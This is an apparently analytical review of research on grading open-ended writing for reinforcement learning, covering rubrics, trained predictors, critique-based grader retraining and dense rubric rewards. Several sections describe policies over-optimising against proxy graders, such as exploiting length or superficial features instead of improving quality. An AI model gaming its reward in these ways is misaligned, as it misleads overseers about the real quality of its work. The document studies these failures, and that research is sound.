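The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes. Programs captured a median of only 30% across the humour tasks. The two strongest criteria for jokes were "misdirection/reveal" and "virality/shareability". Misdirection explains why a joke works, but virality is closer to a restatement of the question, since a grader that can tell which jokes people will share can already predict upvotes. A criterion like that relies on what the grader learned about jokes in training, so the 85% overstates how much of the judgement anyone has explained.

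The mathematics tasks use Math Stack Exchange, where the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Programs meant to check correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. The best written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, reached 0.65 to 0.66. This is only weak evidence that correctness doesn't matter, because the programs, which a language model wrote, relied on features such as keywords and structure and could not verify the mathematics as a proof assistant would. Most of the competing answers may also be correct, in which case people would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as clarity.

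The criteria also seem to have given thoroughness too much weight, as the medical rubrics did, when many people asking for help apparently wanted a hint rather than a complete derivation. Among the accepted answers that the criteria predictor underrated, only 19% were complete derivations, compared with 56% of similar accepted answers that both predictors rated well.

The gap was largest for moderators' decisions to remove posts from four Reddit communities devoted to books and writing. Criteria scored 0.606 and the trained predictor 0.889, a share of only 27%. But when the researchers fitted the weights separately for each community, the criteria predictor scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators could have written down most of their standards, but these differed between communities, so one set of weights could not represent them all.

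### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that tacit knowledge must be divided into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. Chicago Reference, describing his book on the subject, defines relational knowledge as things people could describe if someone made the effort. An example is the fact that men have no amniotic fluid, which MYCIN lacked. Somatic knowledge is what bodies can do but people can't describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Taber (2013) writes in *Personal or Collective Knowledge* that Collins locates collective knowledge in society and not in the individual. Whether a pun is stale, for example, depends on how often other people have been making it, so a written list of stale puns would soon be out of date.

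Spangher and colleagues found that gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for community votes and 0.022 for expert curation. They regard this as consistent with collective tacit knowledge, but the evidence is thin. In community votes, the number of judges is nearly the same as the outcome, because a story with more upvotes has had more people vote for it. In their appendix, they warn against drawing conclusions from those counts and say the correlation mostly reflects the difference between votes and verdicts or prizes.

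Training the predictor only on old choices tests Collins's idea more directly. If the trained predictor's advantage comes from social knowledge that keeps changing, that advantage should fade on newer choices. When trained on jokes up to 2018, it led the criteria by only 0.007 on jokes from 2019 and 2020, compared with 0.060 when trained on all years. On press releases, it fell behind the criteria. It lost only about 0.01 on conference papers and BBC articles, and the criteria predictor lost little on any task. The trained predictor's extra knowledge about jokes and press releases therefore seems to go out of date quickly, though it also had fewer examples to learn from in this test.

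The researchers use the word "gap" rather than claiming to have measured tacit knowledge, because they argue by ruling out other explanations and several of those remain possible.

### Estimating the criteria nobody found

The simplest objection is that the researchers didn't find enough criteria. To estimate what they had missed, they used capture-recapture, a method from ecology. To find out how many fish live in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks and releases them, and then fishes again. If nearly every fish in the second catch has a mark, few remain uncaught.

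Here, language models proposed criteria in repeated rounds, and the researchers counted how many proposals in the latest round were new. Their limit on the value of the undiscovered criteria was

missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the gain in AUC from the latest round and μ is the proportion of its proposals that nobody had made before. If a round added 0.01 and 40% of its proposals were new, undiscovered criteria could add at most 0.01 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.007.

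This assumes that the models find the most valuable criteria first. When the researchers cut earlier searches short and checked what later rounds added, the limit held at all 30 points they tested. But the method can't count a criterion that no language model would ever propose.

For stories, the conclusion is convincing. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668, far below the trained predictor's 0.792. On several other tasks, undiscovered criteria could close the gap completely:

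| Task | Gap | Most that undiscovered criteria could add |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | 0.025 | 0.130 |
| Entries that a comedy show's staff picked | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| The BBC's most-read articles | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Papers picked for a spotlight or talk | 0.050 | 0.086 |

The BBC limit is probably too high, because the last rounds of that search added almost nothing. But these results don't support the researchers' general claim that more criteria would not close the gaps.

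Language models generated the criteria for the study, drawing partly on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. No specialist wrote any for the study, and an experienced editor or conference reviewer might have added some that the models would not generate.

### Better wording and stronger graders

Rewording the criteria helped most with papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions for the 24 strongest criteria, which raised their AUC from 0.642 to 0.694. One likely reason is that the new wording reduced the share of answers the grader marked "not applicable" from 27% to 8%. The trained predictor still scored higher, at 0.777. On the other two tasks tested, the new wording changed the AUC by only about 0.01.

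Changing the grader also made little difference. Seven graders from several companies had AUCs within about 0.03 of one another on two tasks, and combining all seven added at most 0.005 to the best one's score. None was among the strongest models of 2026, so a frontier model might do better, but the researchers extrapolated to an ideal grader and estimated a gain of at most 0.031.

The researchers also tried to name what the criteria had missed. Two people and two language models read texts that the trained predictor had judged correctly and the criteria predictor had not. The two people most often mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty. When the researchers added the readers' descriptions as new criteria, the gap shrank on six of 15 tasks, by at most 0.025, and grew on most of the others.

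Novelty is hard to grade because it depends on what readers have already seen. When the criterion was whether regular readers would find a joke cheap or overused, the grader marked 99% of jokes as meeting it. It saw one joke at a time, so it couldn't tell which ones the forum's readers had already seen many times. A comedian who had never visited the forum would have the same trouble.

### Cues unrelated to quality

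The trained predictor can also gain from cues that have nothing to do with quality, such as the dateline on a press release. The researchers listed these cues for 13 tasks and removed their influence with a statistical correction. For stories they listed 70, including the number of blank lines. The correction lowered the trained predictor's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The 57% share uses the uncorrected figure, and using the corrected one raises it to 0.165/0.237 ≈ 70%.

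After the correction, the trained predictor still beat the criteria on only three of the 13 tasks: story upvotes, paper citations and a task about public comments, where its lead was within the margin of error. This seems to weaken the claim that gaps exist in every field, but the test is harsh. Longer stories may also be better, and the correction removes everything associated with length, including quality. The researchers also compared the corrected predictor with an uncorrected criteria predictor, which could still benefit from the same cues. They reasonably consider the other ten tasks uninformative, but the evidence for a gap on those tasks then depends on figures that may include irrelevant cues.

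For stories, they also ran a fairer test that let the criteria predictor use the cues too, and the trained predictor still added almost 0.10. Posting time was a bigger problem, because timing and position in the thread predicted a story's upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the trained predictor did by reading the story. When the researchers compared only stories at similar positions in their threads, the trained predictor led by 0.057 to 0.089. The gap for stories is therefore probably real but smaller than the headline figures.

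### What the trained predictor learned

Something missing from a list of criteria may still be easy to put into words. The researchers had a language model describe each story in about 60 words, without showing it the upvote count, and then trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. With all 76,867 training examples, it scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the stories themselves. The criteria predictor scored 0.665, so the descriptions preserved 77% of the stories' advantage over the criteria.

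In a smaller version of the test, removing all praise and criticism from the descriptions barely changed the result, so the descriptions worked by reporting what happened in the story, not by passing on the model's opinion. For example, they mentioned a comic twist or subversion in 41% of the popular stories and 31% of the others. Most of what the criteria missed could therefore be described in words for each individual story, but nobody had managed to write down a general rule connecting such plots to popularity. The predictor learned that connection from tens of thousands of examples.

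For citations, the criteria missed a different kind of knowledge, apparently about which topics other researchers were citing. When the researchers also gave the criteria predictor a measure of how well the most similar papers in the training data had done, its AUC rose from 0.627 to 0.746 in this test, closing nearly half the gap. The same addition did not improve predictions for jokes.

Memory may explain some of the rest. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on web text up to December 2023, which probably included discussion of the most famous papers. For example, the trained predictor identified the highly cited paper that introduced graph convolutional networks, which are now in many textbooks, but the criteria predictor did not. The citation gap was 0.279 for papers up to 2019 and 0.088 for those from 2022 onwards, as one would expect if memory played a part. On five other tasks, the researchers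 found no sign that the gap was larger for texts that could have been in the training data. They couldn't run this check on citations, which have the largest gap in the table, because none of those papers appeared after the cutoff.

### Whose judgement the outcomes record

Many of these choices are not expert judgements. The person who accepts a mathematics answer needed help with the question. Reddit votes reflect the taste of Reddit's readers, which may differ from a professional editor's.

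Even where experts made the decisions, the predictors often had less information than the experts. Reviewers could read the whole ICLR paper, but the two predictors had only its abstract and some basic information about it, so they lacked most of what a reviewer would use to judge an experiment's design. The average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, well above the trained predictor's 0.777. The gap between the two predictors on this task therefore measures what written criteria miss in abstracts.

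A small gap between the trained predictor and the written criteria can mean that the predictor had too few examples, so the small gaps in expert curation don't establish that experts' taste is easier to write down than the public's. On one list of the year's best very short stories, the criteria did slightly better than the predictor, at 0.605 against 0.593, but both figures are close to guessing and the dataset had only 1,568 stories. On two other tasks, the predictor had almost no lead when it learned from an eighth of the data, and its lead grew as the researchers added more.

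### Selection regret

A developer who uses a grader to choose the best of several answers cares less about AUC than about how often it picks the right one. Spangher and colleagues measured this as selection regret. For each group of competing texts, such as the answers to one question, each predictor names its favourite. Then

regret = how often the trained predictor picks a winner − how often the criteria predictor does

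On 992 mathematics questions, the trained predictor picked the accepted answer 56.8% of the time and the criteria predictor 50.1%, so regret was +0.067. A random pick would have been right 42.4% of the time. The two predictors chose different answers on 45% of the questions. Among these, only the trained predictor was right on 218 questions, and only the criteria predictor was right on 152. For stories written to the same prompt, regret was +0.061.

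The largest regret is +0.171, for citations, but it adds no new evidence. Papers do not compete in small groups, so the researchers compared every highly cited paper with every other paper, which amounts to calculating the difference in AUC again. The same applies to the two other academic tasks. Regret was positive on ten of the 13 remaining tasks, zero on two and negative on one, a cartoon caption contest in which neither predictor had access to the cartoon. Several of the ten positive results come from 20 groups or fewer.

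The researchers recommend measuring the gap before choosing a reward, and they expect prompts and rubrics to be enough where it is small. But a small gap does not guarantee good choices. Accepted mathematics answers had a smaller gap in AUC than votes on answers (0.012 against 0.048) but higher regret (0.067 against 0.041). When the best candidates are close together, even a slightly worse grader will often pick the wrong one.

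### When each predictor ranks the other's favourite

Spangher and colleagues also looked for signs that rewarding texts for meeting the criteria would damage the qualities the criteria omit. They had language models write stories, jokes and mathematics answers, and mixed these with texts by people. Each predictor then ranked the texts in each group and selected the top one.

For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria predictor chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The trained predictor chose a first-person account with no dialogue that begins, "I was never one for grand gestures". Each ranked the other's top choice around tenth out of 22.

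Across 852 groups, the trained predictor's top-scoring text ranked higher than 71% of the texts, on average, by the criteria predictor's scores. The criteria predictor's top-scoring text ranked higher than 69% by the trained predictor's scores. The main text gives these figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger than it is. The researchers' explanation is that the trained predictor learns most of what the criteria reward and some of what they omit, so its top-scoring texts score well with both predictors.

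The difference of two percentage points is barely distinguishable from zero, and it went the other way for mathematics answers. The researchers also acknowledge a theoretical problem with the explanation. If two scores are jointly normally distributed, the text that scores highest on each should do equally well on the other, even if one score contains more information. The criteria predictor's coarse marks could have caused the difference instead. No people judged the generated texts, so nobody knows which score's top-scoring texts readers would have preferred.

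The researchers did not train a policy on the criteria, and choosing the best of about 20 texts applies far less optimisation pressure than training does. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training runs are better evidence that rewarding criteria can harm qualities the criteria leave out.

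## Stories and research plans: retraining the grader on written critiques

A fixed rubric covers only the faults its writers thought of before training. Experts could instead keep reading the policy's work as training proceeds and write down what is wrong with it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on short stories and on plans for experiments in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They were interested in tasks where experts can judge the work well but have time to read only a small part of it.

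Stronger language models took the place of human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the plans. This let Ye and Benton ask for far more judgements than they could have bought from people, but it leaves open whether human experts' critiques would work as well. Claude writes a critique and then picks a score based on it, so the critique probably contains most of what decided the score. A human expert's critique may leave out what decided the score, just as the shoppers choosing stockings never mentioned position. Human experts also get tired and disagree with one another.

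### The training loop

The policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 for plans. In each case, the same model also served as the proxy, the cheap grader that supplies the reward. Each story was about 1,000 words long, on a suggested topic. Each plan described the best first experiment for a real research proposal, in enough detail for someone to carry it out in about a week. The expert model wrote a long critique of each piece it judged and scored the piece from 0 to 100.

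Training then went in rounds:

1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores.
2. Have the expert score some of the new work, to check that its quality is still rising.
3. When the expert's scores fall, stop and collect critiques of the policy's latest work.
4. Update the proxy using those critiques, and carry on training.

Researchers had already retrained graders using comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy went wrong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Anthropic retrained its reward models on fresh comparisons in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Ye and Benton's main change was to collect written critiques.

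The second step matters because the researchers found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In the rubric experiments, they checked 100 outputs every 50 training steps and stopped training if the expert's average score had dropped by more than a standard deviation.

They also tracked how well the proxy and the expert agreed about different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the expert scores four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the proxy scores them 60, 55, 75 and 70. Subtracting each grader's average leaves −15, −5, +5 and +15 for the expert and −5, −10, +10 and +5 for the proxy. Multiplying the two numbers for each story and adding the products gives +250, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. If the total is positive, a small step of training on the proxy's scores should raise the expert's scores too.

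In practice the expert's scores sometimes fell even when the correlation was positive. One possible reason is that the calculation assumes gradual change, but a policy can suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy. Measuring the correlation precisely also took about 1,000 expert scores, so using it as a warning sign requires a lot of expert work.

### Performance gap recovered

Ye and Benton report their results as the performance gap recovered, a measure that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It is the share of the possible improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

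performance gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Suppose a policy's stories score 40 before training and 80 after training on the expert's own scores. A method that raises the score to 60 recovers (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 50% of the gap.

To find the best score, Ye and Benton had the expert grade every output in training. This raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped when the outputs began to become too similar, so the best score depends partly on when they chose to stop. The table compares the other methods with this direct training.

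| How the proxy changed | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | Checks only | 39% | Checks only |
| Rubric in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, smallest run | About 80% | 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, largest run | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | Not given |

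For plans, the rubrics did no better than leaving the proxy alone. The difference between 39% and 35% is 0.7 points on the expert's scale, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so it could easily be chance. Haiku already judged plans fairly well with the basic instructions. Even the runs with an unchanged proxy used some expert feedback, because the expert's scores determined when training stopped.

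Recovering 100% means that Claude Opus rated the results as highly as those from direct training, though a novelist or a researcher might not.

### Why revised rubrics stopped helping

To write a rubric, the expert model read ten outputs along with its own gradings and the proxy's, and looked for things the proxy had missed or weighted wrongly. It wrote 20 candidate rubrics for stories and ten for plans. Ye and Benton kept the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's on 800 expert-graded stories or 960 expert-graded plans. Most of the expert samples therefore went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and very few into writing them.

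Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After that, the proxy gave almost everything high marks even with a fresh rubric, which left the policy little to learn from. *RARE* (2026) found a similar effect while training a model to write video scripts. As training went on, a growing share of the original criteria had at some point resulted in full marks for all eight scripts being compared.

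Ye and Benton revised the rubrics with stricter criteria, but this generally failed to restore the proxy's original level of agreement with the expert. They think that optimising against a proxy makes its judgement harder to change through its prompt. This is plausible, because a grader has to recognise an unearned ending before it can apply a rule to mark one down, and by the time the rubric is revised, training has favoured the endings that the grader misjudges.

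Other ways of using the prompt did no better. A prompt with five complete examples of the expert's grading led to faster over-optimisation than one with a rubric. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35% of the gap with around 5,000 expert samples, but didn't help with research plans. It also made no difference whether the expert critiqued random outputs, ones the proxy scored inconsistently, or ones on which the two graders disagreed most.

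### Critiques compared with scores

Ye and Benton fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score. They started with 3,000 critiques in the smallest runs and 20,000 in the largest, then added half as many more every few hundred steps. The first batch had to be large because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques reduced the story grader's agreement with the expert.

The researchers also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the largest run. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against the graders trained on full critiques.

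This is probably because many features can predict a score. If the best early stories happen to have the fewest similes, a grader can predict their scores by counting similes, and the policy will learn to drop similes without writing better stories. A critique can identify a fault, such as a character explaining the moral, that remains a fault after the policy changes.

But the grader trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before scoring, while the other produced a score directly, so the reasoning may account for some of the difference.

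*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations, using critiques written by people. Its graders all wrote a critique before choosing the better of two answers. Some got a reward only for the right choice, and others got an extra reward when their critique made the same main points as a person's. The second group became more accurate.

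Wang and colleagues also measured how often graders make the right choice for the wrong reasons. In one example, a grader correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but it cited the answer's structure and called both answers accurate, whereas the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, and a smaller specialised grader did so for 44%. These figures may be too high, because a critique could count as flawed for making a fair point that the human critic had left out.

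Ye and Benton also found that the expert's scores were unnecessary on stories. They showed the proxy only the expert's comments, had it write its own gradings with the comments in view, and trained it on the gradings that didn't refer to them. This again recovered about 80% of the gap, so an expert might be able to skip choosing numbers, which Victor Yu had found so hard to do for MYCIN.

Second, the critiques had to cover what the policy did later in training. Ye and Benton used the grader from each round to train a new policy from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's stories, did not.

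### How long would people take?

The reduction in expert samples is large, but the baseline used a very large number of them. The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert samples, 50 times fewer than direct training, which means direct training used roughly 150,000. The smallest fine-tuning run would then have needed about 7,500. If a person took 20 minutes to read a story and write a critique, those 7,500 samples would take 2,500 hours.

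Plans would probably take longer to judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), machine-learning experts compared pairs of research plans, one from a trained model and one from the original model. They had 45 minutes for each pair, and the 300 judgements came to 225 hours. At half an hour per critique, the first 3,000 critiques in Ye and Benton's smallest run for plans would take 1,500 hours.

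The same study also compared models' verdicts with the experts'. The majority verdict of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297, but the experts hardly agreed among themselves. Overall they preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 research goals. If each had independently picked the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, they would have been unanimous on about 37 (0.7³ + 0.3³). No model could match such judges closely, and a grader trained on their critiques would have to learn from people who often contradict each other.

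Goel and colleagues also saw over-optimisation. They graded the policy with a copy of the original model, and its scores kept rising after about step 120, when a stronger model's scores began to diverge from them. They point out that a developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to run this check and would need human experts.

### Adding criteria as new behaviour appears

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, OnlineRubrics, in which the checklist grows during training. People wrote the initial rubrics, which had 49,082 criteria for 3,364 prompts. About two-thirds of the criteria were for expert questions in mathematics and the sciences. Even at a minute per criterion, writing all of them would have taken more than 800 hours before training began.

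After that, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote the new criteria at each step. For each prompt, it compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover. It turned these differences into weighted criteria and merged the duplicates, which left about eight new criteria per prompt.

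For example, a rubric about testing for carbon dioxide might give points only for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks until a comparison reveals the difference. Some of the new criteria required the policy not to switch languages mid-answer, which few chemists would think to put in a rubric.

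Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If an answer's true value is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, then

error in the training update ≤ constant × total weight of the missing criteria

Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the argument assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that the new criteria belong in the rubric. No expert checked the criteria o3-mini added during training.

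The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The ranges cover two versions of the method. One compared the policy's answers with those of the original model, and the other compared them with those of the policy one step earlier.

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (rubric score) | 33.6% | 39.2% | 41.4–41.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (fixed answers) | 34.7% | 36.2% | 37.6–38.1% |
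| AlpacaEval (share of wins) | 30.0% | 46.4% | 54.0–55.0% |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 30.4–31.5% |

The biggest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a model judges answers to general requests. Most of that gain disappeared after the adjustment for length, which suggests that the judge was largely rewarding longer answers. Scores on the other tests all rose slightly.

A later test on HealthBench was less encouraging, with no sign that the criteria added by OnlineRubrics improved on the physicians' fixed rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a larger and a smaller policy. The larger policy scored 37.7% with the added criteria and 38.3% without them, while the smaller one scored 8.0% with them and 27.8% without. Ding and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They also ran each version only once, so the 8.0% score may come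 from a single failed run.

### Rewarding a step before the answer

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) needed far less expert work in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They work at the investment company Vanguard and want to train agents that search financial documents. Their agent rewrites a user's question as a search query, finds passages and uses them to answer the question. They trained only the rewriting step, and based the reward on the query rather than the final answer.

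Specialists graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2 on whether the passages they found answered the question. They also graded each query on four criteria, which became a rubric for a model grader:

rubric score = (0.35 × intent + 0.25 × key details + 0.25 × specificity + 0.15 × form) / 2

Suppose a customer asks whether she can withdraw money from her pension at 55, and the agent searches for "pension withdrawal rules". The query is tidy, so it gets 2 for form, but it might get 1 on each of the other criteria because it leaves out her age. Its score would then be (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30) / 2 ≈ 0.58. In training, the model grader applied this rubric to eight queries for each of 79,000 questions, so about 100 expert gradings guided more than 600,000 automatic ones.

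Bansal and colleagues combined the rubric score with a measure of how many useful passages the query found and how high they ranked. They wanted a reward with many possible values so that fewer groups of attempts would get identical scores, which had also been a concern in training QED-Nano. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the reward is simply 1 or 0, the chance that all n attempts score the same is

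pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard question with p = 0.1 and eight attempts, this is 43%.

| Reward | Questions with the answer in the top three passages | Groups of attempts with different scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (searches with the original question) | 71.9% | – |
| 1 if the search succeeds, otherwise 0 | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Graded search results and the rubric | 73.6–74.0% | About 44% |

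The rubric beats the yes-or-no reward by six points, but it beats leaving the question unrewritten by only two. The graded search results accounted for nearly all the variation in scores but did not improve on the original question, so the two-point gain seems to come from what the rubric rewards. Raising the rubric's share of the total from 15% to 45% made little difference, much as rough weights were good enough in MYCIN and in Dawes's formulas.

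The rubric also made the choice of training target matter less. Bansal and colleagues trained some agents to get the answer into the top ten passages and then tested them on the top three. Compared with agents trained for the top three, these agents did 3.0 points worse without the rubric and at most 0.4 points worse with it.

The experiment's questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and its criteria would suit any search engine, so it didn't test financial expertise. The researchers say they checked the model grader against the specialists' gradings but give no figure for how well the two agreed. They also took the examples in the grader's prompt from the same 100 gradings, which would make that check easier to pass. They suggest that specialists grade some of the agent's new queries from time to time to catch a rubric that no longer fits, but they didn't try this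 during training.
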